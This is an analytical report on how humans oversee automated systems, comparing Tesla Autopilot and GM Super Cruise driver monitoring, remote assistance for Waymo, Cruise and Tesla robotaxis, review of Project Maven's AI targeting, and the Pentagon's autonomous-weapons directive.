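GM announced Super Cruise in 2012 and later promised it for late 2016. In January 2016 the company postponed the launch to 2017. GM's product chief, Mark Reuss, said, "It will come out when it is ready", according to Autoblog (2016).

The evidence doesn't show that GM held Super Cruise back to add driver monitoring. The only reason GM gave at the time was that it was refining the technology and making it safe. A GM representative later told WardsAuto that the company had needed to rethink difficult places such as complicated interchanges, bridges and tunnels, which concerns what the car could handle rather than whether the driver was watching.

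The monitoring was nevertheless part of the design before the car went on sale. Fortune (2016) reported that, according to a November 2016 government letter, Super Cruise would warn an inattentive driver, then slow the car and turn on the hazard lights if the driver did not respond. Barry Walkup, the system's chief engineer, said his team added the camera during development "to insist on driver supervision".

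Axios' *What we're driving* describes the version that went on sale. A green light on the steering wheel showed when it was safe to let go. If the driver looked away for too long, the light flashed and the seat vibrated. The two products differed in several ways from the start:

| | Autopilot, early 2016 | Super Cruise, late 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of attention | Torque on the steering wheel | Position of the driver's head |
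| Hands on the wheel | Required by the manual | Not required |
| Roads | Any with clear lane markings | Interstate highways that GM had mapped |
| Repeated lapses | The driver could keep restarting the warnings | The system locked the driver out |

Super Cruise's restriction to mapped roads may matter as much as its driver-monitoring camera. On a mapped interstate, the driver has fewer kinds of mistake to catch, and a lorry is very unlikely to turn across the car's path. Because the system enforces the restriction, GM did not have to rely on owners to read the manual and obey it.

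GM also undercut its own message by telling buyers in its publicity that hands-free driving would let them "safely complete common tasks", such as adjusting the audio system or taking a phone call, according to Consumer Reports. These tasks are less distracting than a phone game, but promoting them still encourages drivers to do something else while the car steers.

### What the crash counts can show

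Since July 2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA if a partial automation system was on or had been on in the previous 30 seconds. Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents by December 2025, about 85 per cent of the total. No other carmaker, including GM, had reported more than 99.

Better reporting explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. Tesla learned of 83 per cent of its incidents through data that its cars sent automatically. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off, and Ford found out about the San Antonio crash from an online forum. But even without the incidents its cars reported automatically, Tesla has about 415, more than four times the next highest total.

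The rest could reflect how many Teslas are on the road, how often owners use the system, where they drive and how closely the car monitors them. The counts do not include miles driven, so they can't show that Super Cruise is safer per mile or that its camera makes it safer. The case for GM's approach rests mainly on its design. The camera measures something closer to attention, and the software prevents drivers from using the system on roads it was not built for.

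### The lag at each company

Tesla launched Autopilot in the autumn of 2015 without an effective way to check that drivers were watching. The recall came about eight years later. As of December 2026, NHTSA had made no finding that the remedy works, so the lag had reached about eleven years and was still growing. Autopilot fits the "partly caught up" outcome because Tesla has shortened the warning intervals, begun to suspend inattentive drivers and added cameras to newer cars. For its robotaxi service, the company is replacing the driver with a different arrangement.

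Super Cruise comes close to "specified before launch". GM had decided what the driver would do, how the car would check, and what would happen if the driver failed to respond. Its lag is zero if GM also tested those arrangements on ordinary drivers before the autumn of 2017. The launch publicity described the equipment but no such trial, so the evidence is stronger for the design than for the testing. GM's caution meant that it reached the market about a year later than planned and two years after Tesla.

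### Rules on driver monitoring

Since 2024, the European Union has required new car models to have systems that warn distracted drivers, and since July 2026 the requirement has covered all new cars. These systems must track the driver's gaze whether a person or the car is steering, so carmakers selling there can no longer rely on steering-wheel sensors alone to monitor attention.

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter requirements for its top rating. The car has to warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. A glance at the road resets the count only if it lasts two seconds. A car that met these criteria would have warned the Ford driver in San Antonio about his repeated short glances. The tests also cover phones held near the top of the steering wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash.

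The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA to develop a standard with SAE International, an engineering body, and then make it compulsory. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA continued its research alone. In March 2026, the NTSB replaced that request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require cameras that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is watching the road or a phone held in front of it.

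## Remote staff behind driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the best-known driverless taxi service in the United States. Staff in distant offices give advice when a car sends a request for help, but nobody watches any one car continuously. Waymo chose to do without a driver after an early trial in which Google employees supervised a car badly.

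### Google's commuter trial

In autumn 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the freeway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the volunteers merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew they were on camera. One still turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone.

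Later accounts are more alarming. In 2017, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, described test users napping, putting on make-up and fiddling with their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech* reported that Google ended the trial, which it dates to 2013, after someone fell asleep. The company's 2015 account does not mention anyone sleeping. It also doesn't say how many volunteers took part, so the trial can't show how common such lapses were. But the volunteers were employees who had promised to watch the road and knew that Google was filming them, and some stopped watching within weeks.

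Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged. It cited a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and an NHTSA study in which some took up to 17 seconds. A car at 65 mph covers almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. Google decided to build a car that needed no driver, partly because it could serve people who cannot drive. Tesla, by contrast, kept the owner in charge with Autopilot.

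Removing the driver solved the problem of keeping the driver attentive but left two others. A car will sometimes meet a situation it cannot interpret, and someone then has to help remotely. It will also sometimes make a mistake without detecting it, with no driver there to notice.

### How a car asks for help

In remote assistance, staff at a distance advise a driverless car without steering it continuously. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compared it to phoning a friend. Fuller descriptions came in 2026, when Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, likened the remote staff of Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Waymo's reply sets out the process for its taxis:

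1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could carry on safely alone.
2. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right training.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and answers. The task may be as simple as checking whether the car is clean, or the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
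5. The agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any other car.

This usually takes seconds, and the car keeps driving itself in the meantime. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. If the connection fails, the car should pull over somewhere safe by itself. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

A driverless taxi determines when it needs help from remote staff, so the arrangement is neither in-the-loop nor on-the-loop control. It depends on the car detecting that it is in difficulty.

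### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates. Delay is much more dangerous here because the person is reacting to an old picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving unsafe. A car at 65 mph travels almost nine metres in that time. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. These delays matter less for advice because the car still monitors the road itself.

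Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool that comes close, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

Critics think Waymo defines "driver" too narrowly. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that somebody without an accelerator can count as a driver if they supply the one input the car needs. He thinks a Waymo car waiting for help may drop for a few tens of seconds to Level 2, the level at which a human must supervise. Waymo responds to such arguments by saying that the car can always refuse bad advice.

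At least one Waymo car did not correct a remote agent's mistake. It passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended after the agent gave it incorrect information, and the NTSB investigated. Waymo cars were already known to have trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A car that misreads school buses is poorly equipped to correct an agent who misreads one too. This is a single case, and Waymo declined to give Markey details of any others in which remote staff had contributed to a crash or near miss.

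### Cruise's pull-over

When no human can help, companies rely on the car to pull over. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed that pulling over can cause harm. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

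Anyone who could see where the woman was would have kept the car still, but the software moved it without waiting for a person to look. The car did what Cruise had specified it should do after a collision, which was the wrong response in this situation.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive disclosed that remote staff were assisting them 2 to 4 per cent of the time. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, so the question of how humans should oversee Cruise's cars became moot.

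### Questions from Congress

Aurora says it has discussed remote assistance publicly since 2019, but the companies said little about the size of their remote operations until 2026. At a Senate hearing that February, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its remote staff worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Futurism reported that he declined to say how many remote staff Waymo had.

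Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half the agents were in the Philippines.

If these agents had to watch the whole fleet, each would have about 43 cars, far too many to monitor. Answering occasional questions is more manageable. Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if all 70 agents worked around the clock, the average ride could get at most about a minute and three-quarters of human attention. The real figure must be lower, since agents also spend time waiting for requests.

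None of the seven companies would say how often remote staff intervene. Waymo called the information a trade secret and said the number of requests reveals little, because the car resolves most of them itself. Waymo has a point, because a cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that rarely does. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan. That figure would largely avoid the problem Waymo described, and Waymo did not disclose it either.

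In his report, Markey objects to the overseas staff because they hold Philippine driving licences and have slower connections. An extra tenth of a second of connection delay hardly matters when a person takes several seconds to answer. It matters more whether an agent knows what the signals on an American school bus mean. Waymo says it trains overseas agents in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. Markey's office found no federal standards for any of this.

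Remote staff also can't do everything a driver could. After a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

### Tesla withdraws its monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car to watch the drive and step in if necessary. In January 2026, it began offering some rides with no employee aboard.

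This changed the supervisor's job as well as their location. An onboard monitor sees the road throughout the trip and can act on a mistake the car has not detected. Tesla told Markey in a March 2026 letter that its remote operators watch a queue of help requests from cars and passengers, and connect to a car only when software assigns them one.

Tesla gives these operators more power than Waymo does. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph. This could clear a blocked road sooner than waiting for someone to arrive, which would have been useful in Austin. But remote driving also makes delay and the operator's attention matter again, and Tesla gave Markey no figures for delay. Its letter describes tests and audits of individual operators, but doesn't mention the onboard monitors or the evidence that convinced Tesla it could do without them.

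### What California requires

California regulates remote staff more closely than Arizona did when Uber was testing there. A company needs DMV permits to test or deploy driverless cars. The state's rules for driverless testing have required a communication link with a remote operator and a training programme for those operators. Zoox, a robotaxi developer owned by Amazon, said in its reply to Markey that it follows the training rule. Since July 2026, a state law has also let police officers report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer.

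The DMV can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. In November 2026 it used that power on Waymo.

### Into the work zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in Los Angeles in November 2025. The table combines dates from The Washington Times (2026), *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

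| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars enter freeway work zones near Phoenix six times |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| May | Waymo pauses freeway rides nationwide |
| June | Waymo recalls its cars and updates their software |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents involving closed lanes |
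| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways |

Around the same time as the last three incidents, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of another Bay Area freeway while trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. None of the closed-lane incidents in October and November caused a collision or injury, but the DMV cited the danger to construction workers and called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

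The June recall shows why remote staff could not be relied on to prevent this. Waymo had found that its cars either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or did not recognize the work zones. When a car does not recognize a work zone, nothing about the zone triggers a request for remote help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists changes to help identify planned work zones in advance, and more remote assistance for a car that has already entered one. That assistance can help the car get out, but by then it may have driven past workers at speed.

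Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond safely to work zones and emergency vehicles. This condition is sensible because more remote staff would not help a car that doesn't call them. By 30 November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes, but its only remedy by then was to keep them off freeways. It had already fixed a separate fault that could make cars move off when a police officer was signalling them to stay stopped.

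### The crash record

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. In September 2026, the company reported that its cars had been in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have been, or 841 fewer crashes (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026).

Waymo counts the injury crashes its cars were involved in, regardless of who was at fault, and compares them with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance. The published numbers imply about 185 crashes for Waymo and an expected 1,025 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles.

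The expected count is less certain than the actual one because it may compare unlike roads, as Tesla's figures for Autopilot do. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, also cautions that the result depends on the method. But Waymo's figure has some outside support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, is more sceptical because data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than those on human drivers.

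A reduction this large is unlikely to come entirely from a poor comparison. It is good evidence that Waymo's cars, with remote help available, crash less than human drivers on the roads where they have mostly driven. It is weak evidence about freeways, which Waymo opened to passengers late and in only some of its cities. The comparison also covers only crashes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds crash-free miles to the record, so the crash rate can fall even as the problem that worried the DMV gets worse.

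### A replacement for the driver

Waymo fits the "replaced by another arrangement" outcome on city streets. It recognized early that commuters would not supervise a car reliably, so it gave their job to software, with remote staff to advise. Given the crash record, this was probably a better choice than adding more warnings for inattentive drivers.

There is less evidence that Waymo has tested the human part of the arrangement. Waymo (2025) published the results of an outside audit of its remote assistance programme about five years after it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix. Auditors from the certification company TÜV SÜD spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed industry guidance. Waymo's description of the audit doesn't mention any staged failures to test whether agents catch a car's mistakes or whether cars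 reject an agent's mistakes. If only such tests count as catching up, the oversight has lagged behind the driverless rides by six years so far. On freeways, the replacement failed in both spring and autumn, and since November the safeguard has been to keep the cars off them.

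## Project Maven and the approval of targets

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses AI to find objects of interest in images from drones and satellites. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, also helps staff choose targets, match weapons to them and pass on the order to strike. A person has to approve each strike, which makes this in-the-loop control. It is still unclear how carefully people can review the system's recommendations at the pace it makes possible.

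### A tool for watching drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created the project in April 2017 with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted the Pentagon to "move much faster" in adopting machine learning. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the analysis of drone video for the campaign against Islamic State. It would do this by adding algorithms to existing programmes in 90-day sprints.

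Work expected the software to reduce the burden on analysts, but he did not specify what they would do with its output. "Augment" and "automate" imply different jobs, since an analyst with an assistant still watches the video, while one whose task is automated mainly checks results. Work did arrange supervision of the project itself, through monthly reports to him and a steering group that included the Pentagon's lawyers.

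This was easy to defend at the time, because software that labels trucks in a video does not attack anything. The existing arrangement was also poor. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who later led Maven and is now the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on people who spent 16 hours a day looking at screens: "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". His description is consistent with the research on vigilance.

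The team began with six people and concentrated on 38 classes of object, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, citing a recent book on the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, that US forces were using the team's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017.

Commanders soon began using Maven's detections in decisions to attack. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not tell from the detection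 who was in it.

### From video to targeting

Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began using Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early one, in which the software picked out an old tank in satellite images and prompted soldiers to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. That first test "did not go especially well" (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets.

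*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains how Maven improved so quickly. Developers worked beside soldiers in 90-day cycles. The colonel in charge set goals instead of fixed requirements, and the corps commander judged progress by how efficient targeting became. An outside company tested the software continuously, and soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped. Both were real checks, but efficiency is a poor measure of supervision, because a staff that approves bad targets quickly will look efficient until someone examines the results.

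The military then bought the system on a much larger scale. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports the contract that extended it to thousands of users. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cover most of the other steps in the table. A programme of record is a defence project with its own budget line and formal requirements.

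| Date | Step | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Founding memo | Algorithms to detect and classify objects in drone video |
| 2023 | The part of Maven run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency becomes a programme of record | Automated detection in images |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract with Palantir for up to $480 million | The Maven Smart System for five military commands |
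| May 2025 | Contract ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion, through 2029 | Room for expected demand |
| March 2026 | Order to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record by the end of September | Stable funding and a single office in charge |
| 2027 budget request | $2.3 billion for the system and a related platform, the Joint Fires Network | Links between sensors, commanders and weapons |

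By early 2026, every US combatant command had licences for Maven Smart System. NATO members joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and CSIS lists NATO allies among the system's users. An official told Harper (2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*) that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September.

### What the documents require of reviewers

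The published record is much more specific about Project Maven's money and users than about review. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) examined how officials supervised the project's contractors, but its scope did not include whether analysts were catching the software's mistakes.

In his March 2026 order, Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote that the new status would ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and create clear lines of accountability. The passages that DefenseScoop published do not specify what a reviewer must check or how long a review should take. Feinberg also wrote that officials should adjust the timeline of any transition task that would "negatively impact delivery of MSS capability to the warfighter". It is not clear whether the Pentagon met its September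 deadline.

Emelia Probasco, a former naval officer who has studied Maven for several years, told DefenseScoop that the system lacked formal training because it was not yet a programme of record. She also thought it had become so successful "because it has very little structure". This is a strong argument for deferral, since early formal requirements might have produced a worse system, or none. But deferral also meant that tens of thousands of people were using Maven before the military had a standard way to teach them when to doubt it.

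Probasco notes, however, that Maven operates within the Army's existing rules for approving targets, and the military also has general policies on autonomous weapons and responsible AI. The targeting rules already determine who may approve a strike. They may be enough if the software only delivers the same evidence sooner, but this is less clear when it also selects the evidence and greatly increases the number of decisions.

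### From detection to strike

The table puts together the steps that Probasco and CSIS describe. The exact procedure varies between units, and much of it is classified.

| Step | What the software does | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Draws a yellow box around a possible target | An analyst accepts or rejects the label |
| Nominate | Moves the detection into a targeting workflow | A user decides whether it is worth pursuing |
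| Validate | Displays intelligence and the positions of friendly forces and civilians | Staff decide whether the target is lawful, and how urgent it is |
| Match | Ranks available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike | Staff choose one |
| Approve | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses |
| Strike | Passes the order to the firing unit | The unit carries it out |
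| Assess | Stores images and reports of the damage | Analysts judge what the strike hit |

A person can stop the process at any point before the weapon fires, so Maven's operators have more formal control than a Patriot crew in automatic mode. But the commander who approves a strike depends on the earlier steps. If an analyst accepts a wrong label, it may reach the commander as an established fact.

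Stanley demonstrated the first steps in public in March 2026, turning an object on the screen into a detection in a workflow with a "left click, right click, left click". He said the same work used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. The manual process was slow and created errors, but it may also have given several people a reason to look at a target before anyone fired at it.

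The evidence has become harder to check. An analyst can compare a box around a truck with the image underneath. But by 2024, the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, and the system now includes large language models that summarize those sources, find patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. So far these models have been versions of Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, is now in dispute with the Pentagon over its use. To check a summary, a reviewer has to go back to the sources, which takes up much of the time the summary saved.

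Jason DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, thinks the phrase "human in the loop" hides such differences. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), he objects that it sets no threshold for how much a person must contribute to a decision. Someone who spends an hour on a target file and someone who clicks "approve" without opening it are both in the loop. He would judge systems by whether people have meaningful control over the whole process, including target development, where he sees a gap in regulation.

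### How often the labels are right

According to Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in US military tests reported as of 2024, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. If Maven's rate applied to every label on a screen, analysts would have to catch about 400 errors in every 1,000 labels.

An average like this is of limited use to a reviewer because accuracy depends heavily on the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. Snow in Ukraine also caused problems. An analyst who learned to trust the software in one country could therefore be badly wrong to trust it in another. The models have probably improved since these tests, but the Pentagon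 does not seem to have published newer figures.

These rates also measure only whether the software recognizes an object. The software can correctly identify a building even when the intelligence about who uses it is ten years old.

### Seconds per decision

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon. Probasco found that about 20 people using the system could match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The figure compares an exercise with a war, and it measures output, not whether the smaller team made more mistakes.

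Much of the saving in staff must come from automating drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said that before such tools people spent "like 3 percent" of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data together. But a team that produces the same output with a hundredth of the staff has a hundredth of the working time for each target. If Cukor's rough figure applied to the 2003 cell, the new team's entire working time would be about a third of what the old staff spent on analysis alone. The real loss of analysis time could be much smaller, since many of the 2,000 probably did other work, but automating the drudgery doesn't by itself guarantee that reviewers have as long to think as before.

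Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. That is one every 3.6 seconds. If a 20-person cell split the work equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two people.

The goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, can be used to calculate how many people a careful review would need. If each decision took half an hour, 500 reviewers would have to work at the same time. Twenty people could meet the goal only if most decisions needed very little thought, or if the reviewers relied on the software's output instead of thinking the decisions through themselves. A longer review would not guarantee a better one. The calculation also does not show that anyone approves a strike after 3.6 seconds, because the goal is an aspiration, many people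 can work at once, and some decisions are easy, such as rejecting a box drawn around a tree.

The pace in the war with Iran was lower. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, or one every 86 seconds. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Even at the first day's rate, about 63 people working eight-hour shifts could have given each target a half-hour review, and planners had presumably examined many of those targets before the war began. The number of strikes alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the reviews were hasty.

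Commanders also have some choice over how quickly targets must be reviewed. The Patriot crews in 2003 had a minute or less because they thought a missile was heading for them, and a mobile rocket launcher may leave equally little time before it drives away. But a building stays where it is, so when reviewers have only moments to consider a fixed target, the deadline usually comes from the plan of attack, and commanders can change it.

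### Final decisions and formalities

The Pentagon says that people decide every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds. A former senior defence official who criticized the Pentagon's secrecy about Maven still rejected the idea that AI was running the war. CSIS argues that human checks on AI labels let staff work faster without losing rigour, but it offers no measurements of how well those checks work.

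Critics mostly accept that a person gives the final approval, but they doubt that this provides much oversight. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, who called the time operators have to review intelligence "exceedingly small". GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's similar view that the ability to cross-check is eroding. She says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards.

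The Patriot shootdown of the American F/A-18 is a precedent. In a 2019 report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Larry Lewis, a specialist in civilian harm, found that the operator had approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". But Hawley doubts that the officer in charge meant to order a launch at all.

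Lewis does not think slower, manual targeting was safe. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same error. He is more concerned with whether anyone assesses the results afterwards. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, goes further, objecting that no rule requires a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm.

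Shabibi analysed US operations in Somalia during Maven's early years for Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, and found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm to civilians. The article's headline refers to increased harm. But the number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so nobody outside the government can separate its effect from other changes in the campaign.

### The school in Minab

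On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor. US officials have confirmed to several news organizations that American forces were involved. No one seriously disputes that US forces were using Maven on a large scale that day.

The software's role in this strike is only alleged. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Within weeks of the strike, commentators had connected it with automation. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cited a Ukrainian drone developer who saw in it a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but this opinion about a type of error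 is not evidence of how this one happened.

Each reported cause would also point to a different fault in the oversight. If the school was on an old list of military sites, Maven may have passed on a human mistake faster than anyone could correct it. If the software nominated the building, the fault lies earlier in the process. If someone did raise a warning, the important question is why it didn't stop the strike. To tell these apart, investigators would need to establish where the target came from, what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it.

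Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. That may be changing. By November, Palantir was promoting civilian protection as part of its business, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

### Nine years without a published test

Based on the public record, Maven fits the "partly caught up" outcome. Commanders had the authority to refuse a strike from the start, and the system now gives them much more complete information than the printouts and separate screens it replaced. No published rule appears to set how long a review must last, and no published trial has measured how many bad targets reviewers catch at full speed. Counting from December 2017, the lag is nine years. A classified test could shorten it, but outsiders would not know.

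The Pentagon already has most of what such a test requires. Its 2025 guidance, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems*, calls for testing "calibrated trust", meaning whether people rely on a system about as much as it deserves. Scarlet Dragon brings operators, developers and testers together, and can end with live fire at practice targets. Organizers could slip schools, hospitals and out-of-date records into the target list, run the exercise at wartime pace, and count how many of these entries the staff approve.

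## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and its drone programmes

A person must approve each strike that staff plan with Maven, but some weapons can select and attack targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on these autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

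The directive requires senior officials to check that people can supervise certain weapons before the military uses them. No such policy existed when the Army fielded Patriot. But the first check comes after research, prototyping and initial experiments, so the directive itself leaves the question of oversight until after the demonstration. That order is reasonable if the checks take place and their findings can still change the design.

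### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised directive, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although officials sometimes speak as if it did. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement, apparently from the Pentagon, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 revision, calls this a myth. According to Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the directive instead requires an informed human decision before the military uses force.

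He illustrates the difference with a future missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can overrule in flight. In his view, people have exercised enough judgment because a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile. In-the-loop control would also require a person to approve the target, but the commander and operator both act before the missile picks one.

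Horowitz defends this reading by pointing out that existing guided missiles work in much the same way, so a requirement for constant human control would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for decades. But the wording is vague enough to cover very different amounts of supervision. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition, and Hawley made the same complaint about "positive human control" of air defences.

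### Two reviews

An autonomous weapon that is not exempt needs senior approval twice, before "formal development" and again before "fielding". The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The research chief joins them for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. The table lists the reviews' main checks beside the five questions that an oversight design has to answer.

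| Question | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | The design allows "commanders and operators" to exercise judgment | Operators and commanders have suitable training and doctrine |
| What do they see? | No specific check | Trained operators can readily understand the controls and see the system's status |
| How long do they have? | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended | No specific check of reaction time |
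| What can they stop? | A weapon that cannot keep to those limits ends the attack or gets further instructions | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
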